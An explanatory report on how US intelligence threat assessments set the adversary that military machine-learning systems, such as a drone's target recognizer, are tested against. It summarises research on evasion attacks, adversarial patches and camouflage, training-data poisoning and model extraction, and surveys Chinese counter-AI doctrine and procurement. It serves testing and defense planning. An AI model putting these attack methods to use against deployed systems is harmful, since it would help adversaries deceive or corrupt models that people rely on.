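# How intelligence threat assessments set the adversary that military AI is tested against

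## Why a test needs a stated adversary

In US defense acquisition, a threat assessment is an official intelligence estimate of the weapons, tactics and technical skill that a foreign opponent could use against an American system, now and throughout its service life. Engineers design the system to counter the estimated threat, and testers base their trials on it. The practice developed around aircraft, radars and missiles, but it now also covers systems that include machine learning, which is software that learns its decision rules from example data instead of having a programmer write them. A typical example is a drone's target recognizer, which developers train on labeled images until it can tell a tank from a truck.

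A recognizer like this can fail because of fog, or because a vehicle appears that was not in its training images. It can also fail because someone deliberately deceives its sensors, corrupts its data, or attacks the model or the computers that run it. Such attacks are called counter-AI. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study of AI testing in the Department of the Air Force, lists adversarial AI among the realistic threats to fielded systems.

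Suppose a developer reports that the recognizer withstands counter-AI. Nobody can test this claim unless it specifies the attacker, who could be anyone from a conscript with a can of paint to a state laboratory with a captured drone and two years to study it. The developer can make the claim testable by stating that the recognizer "withstands attackers up to A", where A is a stated limit on the attacker's knowledge, access, resources and methods. This limit is called the adversary bound.

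### An attacker without limits always wins

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for researchers who build and check defenses, argues that a claim of robustness must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. If the attacker is undefined, the developer can dismiss every successful attack as unfair, so no experiment can disprove the claim. If every attack counts, the claim is false from the start, because an unconstrained attacker can flip bits in the model's weights (the stored numbers that training produced), break the software that feeds it images, plant a hidden flaw during training, or alter a picture until it shows something else.

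The arithmetic leads to the same place. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An ordinary test estimates the average loss over images from the conditions of expected use. A common measure of robustness first replaces each image with the most damaging version of it that the attacker can make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

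Here *D* measures how far the altered image *x′* lies from the original, and *ε* is the largest change the attacker may make. The score depends on the set over which the maximum is taken. If *ε* grows without limit, the attacker may swap a photograph of a tank for one of an empty field, and every model gets the same worst score, so the test cannot be used to compare them.

Mathematical proofs of robustness also depend on a bound on the attacker. Researchers can certify some models, but Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate generally shows only that no change smaller than *ε* succeeds on a particular set of images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the sort that cryptographers can often supply. Developers adopt most defenses because they seem to work, and the field has a history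 of publishing defenses tested against weak attackers, which stronger attackers then broke.

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that protection can end abruptly at the edge of the tested range. They took software that finds people in photographs, added a published defense against printed patches that confuse it, and then enlarged the patches. They measured average precision, which rewards finding people and penalizes false alarms, with a maximum of 100. At the usual patch size, the defended detector scored above 53, against about 37 for the undefended one. At one and a half times that size, the defense gave no advantage against patches designed with it in mind. Against patches designed without regard to the defense, the score stayed above 60, so a tester who used only those patches would have passed the defense at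 every size tried.

Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defense's stated limits, such as one using a larger patch than the limits allow, does not break the defense, because its designers never claimed to stop it. This is fair to the designers, but it offers little reassurance to a soldier, whose opponent is not bound by those limits.

### Why random conditions are a poor stand-in for an opponent

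Testers ordinarily choose conditions to represent expected use, with set numbers of runs at night, in dust and at long range. This is the right method for weather, but it reveals little about an opponent who looks for the system's weak spots. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. The chance of seeing even one failure in a million tests is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1 percent.

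That system performs very well against weather. But if an opponent can find the one condition that makes it fail and reproduce it, for example by painting a pattern on every vehicle, the old failure rate no longer applies. The new rate depends on how often the opponent can display the pattern and on whether they can find it, which takes knowledge of the model, a similar model to practice on, or many tries. So a worst-case test needs a clear statement of the attacker's means just as much as a robustness claim does.

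The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has addressed part of this problem. Its 2024 manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, calls for an independent set of test data that shares no item with the training data and that developers never receive. The set must include examples unlike those in the training data. This guards well against a model that has memorized its training data or been tuned to the test, but it does not specify an adversary. The manual lists robustness against adversarial inputs as a measure of model performance, and says that model testing "may include" performance under adversarial attack. Neither phrase has a definite meaning until someone specifies the attacker. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, on the ground that test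 procedures for them are not yet mature.

Testers earlier in the process have the same trouble. The Department of Defense's page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), from the same office, warns of unknown performance in untested scenarios and recommends adversarial testing as one method among many.

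### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

Discussions usually start from NIST's vocabulary, in which an evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer. The attacker may change a digital image too slightly for a person to notice, or may use a physical object. NIST's examples of such objects include printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers that make software misread a road sign. Military equivalents would be a patch on a vehicle's roof, a decoy that a recognition model takes for the real thing, or a camouflage pattern computed to defeat the model.

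This kind of camouflage has limits. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a military communications conference paper from Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, presents splinter-like patterns made from a fixed set of printable colors. Laid over clothing in images, the patterns markedly lowered person detection, and the effect carried over to several families of detector. Recoloring them with a different palette largely cancelled the effect. An opponent would therefore need the right colors as well as the right pattern, so a realistic bound on the adversary's abilities has to cover materials and workmanship as well as algorithms.

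Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself as it passes through a supplier, so that the finished model performs badly in general or misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears. A third kind of attack extracts information. Someone who can submit inputs and read the outputs may learn enough to copy the model (model extraction) or to work out what data it was trained on, and can then use a copy to practice evasion attacks. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity. A weapons program can hardly leave them out of its bound, since an opponent may find it easier to break into the computer than to fool the camera.

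An attacker may have full, partial or no knowledge of the model. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has the training data, the model's design and its settings. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker has none of these and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. "Gray-box" covers the wide range in between, such as knowing the design but not the weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 study that circumvented seven published defenses, argues that any convincing threat model should grant the attacker at least the design, the training method and the ability to submit queries. A model that resists a fully informed attacker will also resist an uninformed one, but the reverse does not hold.

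Keeping a model secret also gives limited protection, because an attacker can develop an attack on a public model and then use it against the secret one. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using only public models, then showed them to commercial AI systems whose design and weights they did not know. In two of their tests, on identity manipulation and on evading explicit-content filters, the attacks succeeded between 22 and 100 percent of the time across six systems, using techniques that researchers have known for a decade. The attackers could submit the altered files directly, which an opponent facing a drone's camera usually cannot do, but that obstacle comes from limited access rather than from the model's secrecy.

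The bound on the adversary needs separate entries for knowledge and access, because an adversary can have one without the other. A state that has captured a drone may know everything about its model but be unable to alter the training data, while a bribed employee at a labeling contractor may be able to poison that data without knowing anything about the model.

### Who sets the limit

An engineer can simply choose A. Much academic work does this, commonly by allowing the attacker to change every pixel by some small amount. One defended model in the clothing study was trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, less than 2 percent of the brightness range. It scored about 94 on people whose clothes had a random pattern and 6 when the pattern was adversarial. The training limit was precise but unrelated to clothes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such limits match real threats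 poorly, but argue that a model that fails even within them will almost certainly fail under realistic attack too.

Real attackers can also use cruder methods than those in the research literature. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the software had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimization. An engineer who relies on the research literature to guess at the attacker may therefore prepare for the wrong one. Without a stated adversary, the office that has to deliver a weapons program's system would also be deciding how hard its own test should be.

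A technical standard removes that conflict of interest. So far, however, standards bodies have mostly produced a shared vocabulary for machine learning. NIST names the kinds of attack and the capabilities each requires, and it regards the acceptable level of risk as highly dependent on context. A single fixed level of attacker for every user would suit neither a bank nor an air force.

Cryptographers answer this differently, by assuming the worst. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a designer supposes that the enemy knows everything about the system except a small, replaceable secret. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same for machine learning. The rule is sound for what an attacker knows, and testers can follow it without any intelligence about the enemy. It does not work for access and resources, because an attacker with unlimited access always wins. Somebody has to state what the opponent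 can access, build and afford. These are factual questions about a foreign country. For example, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), some of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, built heat-activated clothing to evade detectors, and a tester would need to know whether it will ever reach soldiers.

The Department of Defense relies on intelligence services to answer factual questions about foreign countries. *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), a Department instruction to all the services, requires programs to use intelligence in every phase and to write engineering specifications that exceed the threat's parameters. The main vehicle is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, an assessment tailored to one program. It includes critical intelligence parameters, the thresholds at which a foreign capability may compromise the system's mission. But an intelligence estimate can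 be too low. A program that also relied on the estimate for what the attacker knows, instead of assuming the worst, would lose a margin of safety that Kerckhoffs' principle provides without any estimate.

### Where testing falls in a program

A major US weapon passes through a fixed sequence of phases, set out in *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)* from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the Department's school for acquisition staff. Officials first compare possible solutions. The program then moves to prototypes and firmer requirements at Milestone A, to full engineering development at Milestone B, and to production at Milestone C, at a low rate to begin with. Before each step, a senior official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the program may go ahead. A program manager runs the work throughout. The system reaches initial operational capability (IOC) late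 in the sequence, when the first units can use it, and years of operation and upkeep follow. Software and rapid prototypes can take shorter routes.

Developmental testing, done mainly in the engineering phase, checks whether the system meets its technical specifications and helps the program manager find and fix faults while changes are still cheap. After Milestone C, an independent agency conducts operational testing to determine whether the system works in the hands of its users under realistic conditions. By law, major programs may not go beyond low-rate production without operational testing. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, before a program under special oversight goes beyond low-rate production, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to the Secretary and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are effective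 and suitable for combat. The Department of Defense (2024) reissued the general rules for operational testing on the same day as the manual on AI.

The threat estimate governs both kinds of testing. The 2020 instruction directs testers to use the threat expected at least ten years after IOC, usually written IOC+10. If a drone reaches its first units in 2032, tests held perhaps a year earlier must therefore pit it against the opponent that analysts expect in 2042. For operational tests, whatever stands in for the enemy must also have passed a formal check that it portrays the threat accurately.

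## Getting the threat report written and validated

A service intelligence center, a military service's technical intelligence body, writes the threat report for a weapon, known as the VOLT report. The office building the weapon requests the report through an acquisition intelligence analyst, who takes the program's questions to the intelligence agencies and brings back answers. The analyst files the formal request, known as a production requirement, in an online system that the agencies share. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes these steps as optional guidance, and a program follows its service's own guide where the two differ.

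The work starts with a Threat Steering Group, which brings together the program office, its analyst, the testers, and representatives of the intelligence center or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 14-411 Space Force Acquisition Intelligence* (2026) adds DOT&E representatives for programs that office oversees. The group lists the system's key performance parameters (the few figures it must reach to be militarily useful), its critical components, and the foreign threats that could affect either. For the drone in the earlier example, one parameter might be the distance at which the recognizer can tell a tank from a truck. If the group does not list the recognizer's model as a critical component, the intelligence center has little reason to study attacks on it.

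Under the Department of the Air Force's (2025) instruction on acquisition intelligence, analysts in program offices take program direction from the program manager, who may not welcome a threat that forces a redesign. They must also follow the intelligence community's analytic standards and report biased analysis up the chain of command or through an ombuds office. In the U.S. Space Force, the service's intelligence chief settles disputes over how to interpret finished intelligence for space programs. These safeguards help when someone slants the evidence, but they help less when the steering group has left a question out.

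### Which programs get a report

Every major capability acquisition, meaning a program that goes through the full sequence of milestones, and every program on DOT&E's oversight list must have its own VOLT report. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, other programs can share a report if their systems perform similarly and will enter service at about the same time. A rapid prototype or an urgent purchase can have one if the intelligence organizations are able to produce it.

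A program may often have no validated threat report. The guidebook describes defense intelligence as "task-saturated" and says that demand exceeds production capacity. It advises analysts in program offices to fill the gap by writing their own assessments from finished intelligence, open sources and unfinished reporting, because such a report is often better than none. No intelligence body validates these assessments. That's reasonable for a program manager who needs a rough picture of the enemy quickly. It is a weaker basis for setting limits on the adversary in a test, because the office that has to pass the test has also written the description of the opponent. A machine-learning component that the Department buys as software or as a rapid prototype could reach its users with only an unvalidated assessment of this kind, unless the program is under DOT&E oversight.

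The U.S. Space Force applies a broader rule, forming a steering group for every program it judges "intelligence-sensitive", whatever the cost or acquisition route. A program qualifies if it produces, uses or handles intelligence information at any point in its life, if it needs intelligence staff or infrastructure, or if its managers need threat information to make decisions. A recognizer trained on intelligence photographs of foreign vehicles would qualify on the first ground alone. For programs in the service's rapid-acquisition office, however, the analyst also judges whether the risk of going without intelligence support is acceptable, based partly on how badly other programs need the same scarce analysts.

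### Threat modules

Analysts build a VOLT report from threat modules, each a standing assessment of one class of threat. DIA keeps the modules online in the Defense Intelligence Threat Library and assigns their upkeep to the centers that specialize in each subject. The National Space Intelligence Center, for instance, covers foreign space and counterspace systems. Under the U.S. Space Force's instruction, it must update its modules at least every two years, and each module projects its threat 20 years ahead. A module represents the position of the Defense Department's intelligence organizations on its topic, so a program office cannot simply substitute a milder estimate.

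Analysts tailor the modules to one system. For example, a module might describe a family of heat-seeking missiles and how their seekers are likely to improve. A drone's threat report would add how hot the drone's engine runs, how high it flies, and therefore which of those missiles matter. To do this well, analysts need to know the US system thoroughly. The Department of the Air Force lists complete access to the program's details among the conditions for useful intelligence support, but the data's owner must approve that access.

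The VOLT report, which replaced the System Threat Assessment Report, is built from shared modules. When a center learns that a foreign missile has a better seeker, it revises one module, and every report that draws on that module can take up the change. But errors spread the same way. If the module understates the seeker's performance, every report that relies on it will too, and the programs' separate tests will not expose the mistake because they all start from the same estimate.

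The Air Force and Space Force instructions describe how centers produce modules but do not name one on counter-AI, and the module library is on classified networks. If no module covers a program's threat, its analyst can request a new assessment or ask the agencies to collect the missing information. The Department of the Air Force wants these requests recorded in the program's documents, where a later reviewer could check, for example, whether a drone program ever asked about attacks on its recognizer.

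### Critical intelligence parameters

The VOLT report also lists the program's critical intelligence parameters (CIPs), the foreign performance thresholds that put the US system's mission at risk. The Department of the Air Force says these thresholds can apply to characteristics such as radar cross-section (how large an object appears to radar), armor type or thickness, and acoustics, such as vehicle noise.

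If an American missile can pierce 800 millimeters of armor, its program might set a CIP at 800 millimeters of frontal armor on a particular foreign tank, since the missile may not work as intended against thicker armor. The Air Force wants the threshold to specify quantities and the mix of forces as well as technical figures, and to account for the enemy's doctrine and tactics. Quantities matter because three experimental tanks with thicker armor would be a smaller problem for the missile program than three thousand of them.

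Program sponsors or command analysts draft the CIPs with the intelligence center, soon after the system's key performance parameters are firm. In the U.S. Space Force, the National Space Intelligence Center then validates the wording, monitors the foreign capability, and warns the program if it expects a CIP breach (the finding that the capability has reached the threshold). So the people who want the system also help decide which foreign developments would count against it. They know best where the system is weak, but if the program's engineers overlook something, the intelligence agencies' watch list can omit it too.

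The Air Force's examples are all physical quantities. An analyst can measure armor on a captured vehicle or estimate it from photographs, and a foreign army needs factories and years to thicken it across a fleet. Skill at fooling a recognition algorithm has no comparable unit of measurement. The definition can include this skill because it covers any foreign capability, but the Air Force gives its analysts no example involving an algorithm to follow.

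The authoritative definition of a critical intelligence parameter (CIP) is hard for outsiders to consult. The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction on acquisition intelligence cites a June 2018 DIA directive for the definition and a companion DIA instruction of the same date for the use of CIPs in VOLT reports. It lists both as available on SIPRNet, the Department's network for information classified up to secret. Public documents therefore paraphrase the definition, and their versions differ. A breach occurs when foreign progress *exceeds* the parameter in the Department's guidebook, but when the foreign capability *attains* the threshold in the Space Force's February instruction. The Space Force's April memorandum expands CIP as "Capability Intelligence Parameters" without explaining the change, which may be a slip.

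The difference between reaching and exceeding a threshold hardly matters for armor. It could matter for machine learning, where some important thresholds are yes-or-no conditions that an opponent can meet but not exceed, such as having obtained a copy of the model.

### Looking ten years past first use

The Department of Defense's instruction applies the IOC+10 minimum to testing and also to the acquisition strategy, the initial comparison of possible solutions, contracting, engineering plans, and the plans for protecting the program's secrets and for supplying the system with intelligence data.

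The length of the forecast depends on when someone uses it. For the drone due in 2032, officials who compare possible solutions in 2026 have to look 16 years ahead, to 2042. Testers in 2031 look 11 years ahead, to the same year, with five more years of evidence about what the opponent has done. The early forecast is less certain, but it shapes the choices that are hardest to reverse, such as which sensor the drone carries and whether the model can be replaced after delivery.

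A module that looks 20 years ahead usually covers this horizon. One finished in 2026 reaches 2046, and the drone needs a forecast only to 2042. But a satellite entering service in 2038 needs one to 2048, which is beyond the 2026 edition. The drone's later years can also fall outside the forecast. If the Air Force keeps it for 25 years, until 2057, the last 11 of those years lie beyond any module that existed when officials chose the design. Updates every two years extend the forecast as the program proceeds, but they come too late for decisions officials have already made.

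The rule is a minimum, and the intelligence staff can look further ahead. The U.S. Space Force's charter for its steering groups directs analysts to assess the threat ten years after initial operational capability (IOC) or in periods that match the system's life. Its April memorandum calls for an assessment of the threat behind a new requirement at IOC and throughout the system's expected life. For a long-lived satellite, that standard is much more demanding than ten years, and the existing modules could meet it only in part.

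### Who validates the report

Threat validation is the review by which an intelligence body endorses a threat report for use in acquisition. DIA does this for the largest programs, which the Department of Defense's guidebook identifies as acquisition categories ID and IAM. The Department's top acquisition official is normally the milestone decision authority for a category ID program, and IAM was the equivalent category for large information systems. The Space Force's 2026 instruction mentions only ID. The Department of the Air Force's glossary counts a program as major if it is expected to cost more than $525 million for research, development and testing, or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. A major program is not necessarily in category ID.

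Below that level, the services do the validation. In the U.S. Space Force, the National Space Intelligence Center both writes the tailored assessments and validates them at the service level. The author and the validator may be different people, but they work for the same organization and probably start from the same assumptions. This is a modest weakness for a satellite jammer that the center has followed for decades, but a more serious one for counter-AI, where an outside reviewer might well notice something that the center's specialists in foreign satellites had missed.

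### What validation attests

Because DIA keeps its detailed rules on a classified network, the public standards for intelligence products are the best guide to what a validator can check.

ICD 206, a directive that binds the whole intelligence community, sets out how analysts must source the information in the products they circulate. The Department of the Air Force goes further and wants program offices to understand how analysts derived the data behind a threat assessment, which it calls "critically important when forecasting threats that do not exist yet". An engineer who reads that an opponent will be able to copy the drone's model by 2042 should be able to find out whether the claim rests on an intercepted plan, a published experiment, or an analyst's extrapolation.

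Analysts must also meet ICD 203, a companion directive on the quality of analysis, including its rigor and objectivity. The report must also come from the right organization. Intelligence staff call a product "authoritative" if the body with recognized responsibility for the subject has produced it with analytical tools and methods that it trusts, reviewed it internally and settled any disagreements. A validated VOLT report is therefore based on sourced evidence and accepted methods, and it agrees with the position the Department's intelligence organizations have already taken in their modules.

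A validator in 2026 can examine whether a claim about 2042 follows from the evidence, but none of these checks can establish that the forecast will come true. Requiring agreement with the existing position stops a program from choosing whichever estimate suits it, but it can also hold back an analyst who has good reason to think that the module is out of date.

Validation also depends on what counts as a threat. The Department of Defense begins its definition with an adversary's "intention and capability", then adds the sum of the adversary's potential strengths, capabilities and strategic objectives. Analysts could use the first part to leave out a cheap way of fooling recognizers if they saw no sign that a foreign military meant to use it, but they could include it under the second. The U.S. Space Force uses a version of the broader wording and expressly excludes natural conditions, along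 with mechanical failures that no adversary caused, so a validated report does not show whether a recognizer works in fog.

Intelligence certification is a separate approval from validation, and it applies to a program's requirements and acquisition strategy. Under the Space Force's rules, certification means that threat intelligence has informed the requirement and that the agencies can supply the intelligence the system will need. Neither certification nor validation measures how the American system performs, so a certified program's recognizer could still fail against the first opponent in the VOLT report.

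### Keeping the report current, and doing without it

A VOLT report goes out of date as its modules do. Even with updates at least every two years, an assessment of a missile or a satellite may be nearly two years old when a program uses it. That seems tolerable for hardware that takes a decade to build, but published attacks on machine-learning systems can change a good deal in two years. The U.S. Space Force has analysts in its rapid-acquisition office request a tailored assessment in time for each program's milestones. Its February instruction also required the service to revalidate a program's intelligence certification whenever the threat baseline changed. A new module could therefore reopen a decision on an existing program if someone linked the module to that program.

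When a program gets a waiver for a document that regulation requires, the Department of the Air Force has it record the waiver in its acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the system. If the waived document is a threat assessment, an official reading the strategy can see that it is missing and ask why. The department's instruction does not name the official who grants the waiver. For many internal duties, the Air Force and Space Force assign each requirement a tier from T-0 to T-3, which determines what level of command can waive it for a unit. The Space Force puts the center's duty to produce validated assessments at T-1 and the rapid office's duty to request them at T-2, so different authorities can waive the two duties.

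Waivers also apply to the digital models of enemy systems that engineers use in simulations. The Space Force requires these models to be validated under DIA's authority, and an analyst who wants to use an unvalidated one must apply for a waiver. An unvalidated model may be the only one available for a new kind of attack, and the waiver records that the program is relying on it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

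The instruction on acquisition intelligence appears to still be in force, though the Department has rewritten much of the related policy. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which lists major updates, shows the instruction's publication in September 2020 and, as of June 2026, has no later entry for it. The Space Force still cited the instruction in February 2026. The IOC+10 rule therefore still seems to apply.

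The requirements process has changed much more. For years the Department used the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) to decide what a new weapon had to do. A service described the capability it needed and included a summary of the threat and a section on intelligence support. Joint boards reviewed the more important cases, and DIA validated the threat information in the documents that mattered most to the joint force. In August 2025 the Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum on reforming the process, and the next day the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a plan to end JCIDS or move programs out of it. According to the university's log, a Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS on January 15, 2026.

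Under the U.S. Space Force's February instruction, programs already in JCIDS may continue under the old rules if they meet the conditions in the Joint Chiefs' memorandum, and new programs follow the replacement procedures. The service now aligns intelligence certification with Key Operational Problems, which are areas where the Department needs to improve, according to the National Defense Strategy. The service's intelligence staff certify the requirements it manages, and a Joint Staff office certifies those under joint management. DIA keeps its role in validating tailored threat assessments for category ID programs.

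The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction still refers programs to the JCIDS manual when they assess whether the agencies can support a requirement. The Space Force also tells its intelligence center to follow that manual when reporting CIP breaches. A new program can therefore be subject to rules that rely on the JCIDS manual even though it will never go through JCIDS.

The log also lists a second change to Instruction 5000.02, dated April 8, 2026, without describing it. That instruction governs the Department's main routes for buying weapons, software and services. The procurement rule *211.002 Policy* makes it binding on every defense acquisition program, so an amendment can affect an AI-enabled drone program whichever route it takes. The log now labels the instruction a "DOWI", following the Department's adoption of the name Department of War.

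Eight days later, the Space Force's intelligence chief signed the April memorandum, which replaced the February instruction's attachment on certification. The service now issues two certifications. The first accompanies a validated requirement and confirms that threat intelligence informed it. The second comes before the service certifies the acquisition strategy, and it confirms, among other things, that approved CIPs support the capability. Both apply to every Space Force requirement, including those in highly restricted programs.

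The memorandum also has a clause that comes closer to addressing counter-AI than anything in the February checklist. Sponsors "should identify" emerging and disruptive technologies that would seriously degrade the requirement if an opponent fielded them. A sponsor buying a satellite that sorts images with machine learning could reasonably list methods of deceiving the model. But "should" is weaker than the "will" that the service uses for firmer duties, so a sponsor who lists no such technology may not have broken a rule. The February version listed a tailored threat assessment among the elements of certification, and the new text does not. The memorandum lapses after one year, in April 2027, or sooner if the service revises the instruction.

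## Weighing the evidence on foreign counter-AI capability

When a threat report predicts that an opponent will be able to fool a drone's recognizer by 2042, a validator has to ask what evidence supports the prediction. For a missile, the evidence might be a test flight tracked by radar or a captured seeker. Counter-AI work leaves fewer traces, because an engineer can practice deceiving a model indoors on an ordinary computer, and a dummy tank built to fool software can look just like one built to fool pilots. US agencies may hold intercepts and agents' reports on the subject, but they keep those secret. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what foreign officers and engineers write, what their armies try to buy, and what becomes known about their exercises and wars. Most of this evidence concerns China.

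### Doctrine and the military press

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the phrase "counter-AI warfare" for efforts to defeat an enemy's AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a scheme, published in the army's newspaper *PLA Daily* in May 2025, for attacking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power. The *PLA Daily* writers argued that hitting all three at once is the most reliable approach.

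Troops can attack the data by changing what the enemy's sensors pick up. They can coat a vehicle or fit it with emitters to make it look like a different vehicle to radar or a thermal camera, or imitate another engine's vibration. They can also slip junk or corrupted examples into the data that the enemy's software relies on. Attacks on the algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak spots or upset the "reward" signals that steer it, so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. PLA commentators also recommend maneuvering in ways that the enemy's software has not learned to expect, which requires no computer skills.

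An opponent can attack computing power by striking data centers and communication links with missiles or hackers, or by flooding the area with electromagnetic noise to tie up the enemy's processors. A drone that runs its recognizer on board doesn't depend on a data center, but noise could still overload it. A tester who had read only the research on adversarial images might leave this kind of overload out of the adversary bound. Doctrine helps set the part of the bound that covers methods, because it shows what an opponent has thought of trying. It gives no figures for how many decoys the opponent can field or how closely a false heat signature matches a real one.

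In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Michael Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, distinguishes the central leadership's guidance from debate among officers, which he describes as robust and often contrarian. Publication in *PLA Daily* brings tacit endorsement by the military establishment but falls far short of authoritative guidance. The three-target scheme is therefore probably acceptable to senior officers, but its publication does not show that any unit has orders or equipment to carry it out. *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024), a Special Competitive Studies Project study of PLA writing on using algorithms to influence people, includes a similar caution that there is often a significant gap between the PLA's doctrine and the effectiveness of its capabilities.

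American readers also risk mistaking their own ideas for Chinese ones. Dahm found Chinese authors using the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, an American model of decision-making, and drawing on the American concept of parallel warfare. Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, predicted that "algorithm confrontation" would matter more in 2026. Their examples of new drones and drone defenses included a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled a hundred drones, a European Union swarm project, and an American anti-drone system. The article shows that Pei and Shi follow foreign news, but it is weak evidence about Chinese equipment.

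The phrase "algorithm confrontation" is also hard to translate, because the Chinese word *duikang* can mean a confrontation between two forces and is also the standard term for "adversarial" in machine learning. A translator could therefore turn a remark about two armies racing to process data faster into one about attacking a model, or the reverse. Official translations can mislead too. In the English version of China's 2019 defense white paper, war is evolving "towards" informationized warfare, meaning warfare organized around networks and data, but Dahm reads the Chinese text as describing an evolution within informationized warfare. A reader with only the English might conclude that the PLA was still approaching a stage that its planners thought had already begun.

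Boasting is another problem. According to the English-language digest Chinascope, a *People's Daily* article of January 1, 2026, described AI-generated decoys and concluded that intelligent electronic warfare was moving from experimental theory to active deployment. An analyst would want to know which unit had the equipment and since when before treating the article as evidence of a capability.

These details may become harder to find. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025) describes Chinese rules, in force since March 2025, that limit military information online, including images and maps of the army's movements and assets. If amateur photographs of decoys become rarer, the rules may be the reason.

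### Procurement notices and products for sale

A request for bids is better evidence of intent than an article, because the buyer has to describe the product clearly enough for a company to make it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They include requests for software to recognize targets, find submarines, merge data from many sensors and advise commanders. The paper describes no request for a product to attack an opponent's AI model.

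The closest requests concern electronic warfare, such as a library of algorithms for interfering with communications, and tools to detect and disrupt satellite signals. These could be used for the attack on computing power, by cutting the links between a drone and the computers that support it. Other requests suggest that the PLA expects opponents to deceive its machines. It wanted software to pick out camouflaged personnel, help missiles tell targets from background clutter, and detect deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio). One request for deepfake detection called for four models and three sets of test data.

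This absence may result more from how the dataset was built than from what the PLA buys. CSET's researchers counted a request as AI-related if it supported the development or deployment of AI-enabled or autonomous technology. An inflatable tank contains no AI, so a request for one would probably not count, even if the buyer wanted it to fool an AI recognition system. The dataset also excludes classified documents, and the study largely leaves out robotics and autonomous vehicles. The PLA may therefore be buying little counter-AI equipment, or it may be buying it as camouflage or in secret.

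Several Chinese companies sell products that would suit the three-target scheme. Singer and Graham list camouflage that hides a vehicle from radar, infrared and visual sensors, inflatable full-size radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and equipment that generates false radar targets. Some software companies sell tools that attack a customer's own model to find its faults, and an attacker could learn from the same tools. But the fact that these products are for sale does not show that the PLA bought any or that they work against a recognizer. Armies used smoke and radar reflectors long before machine vision. The German camouflage patterns depended heavily on their colors, so a net designed for human eyes may do little against a particular model.

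Procurement evidence can help set the resources in the bound, including time. Many of the PLA's requests allowed only three to six months for completion. An opponent working at that pace could finish four to eight rounds of prototypes in the two years between editions of some threat modules. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether any request led to a working product that the PLA adopted. They infer from the small budgets that the PLA may expect little of each project.

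The researchers used a language model to translate the requests and checked the original Chinese for those on sensing, command and targeting. Even so, they warn that the Chinese for "target detection" may refer to ordinary object detection, unrelated to weapons. Outsiders cannot easily recheck such judgments, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers do not cite individual documents.

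The PLA also looks for ideas through contests. In a separate study, CSET examined 18 nationwide technology challenges in China, whose hosts included the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. More than half concerned drones and ways of stopping them. A contestant might stop a drone by jamming its radio, shooting it down or deceiving its camera, and only the last would clearly count as counter-AI. An analyst would need the contest rules or the winning entries to know which skills the hosts were rewarding.

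### Research papers and Chinese experts' doubts

The Chinese military scientists and their colleagues who built heat-activated clothing to evade detectors showed that they could design and test it, so their published experiment is stronger evidence than a newspaper slogan. Other military research is less concrete. Singer and Graham cite a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists corrupted data, hidden backdoors and adversarial attacks among ways to defeat a model, but this shows only that the researchers know of these methods. *Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare* (Tong and Huang, 2024), a paper from an engineering institute in Chongqing, discusses the balance between attack and defense in general terms and recommends building AI forces faster. Its abstract mentions no experiment.

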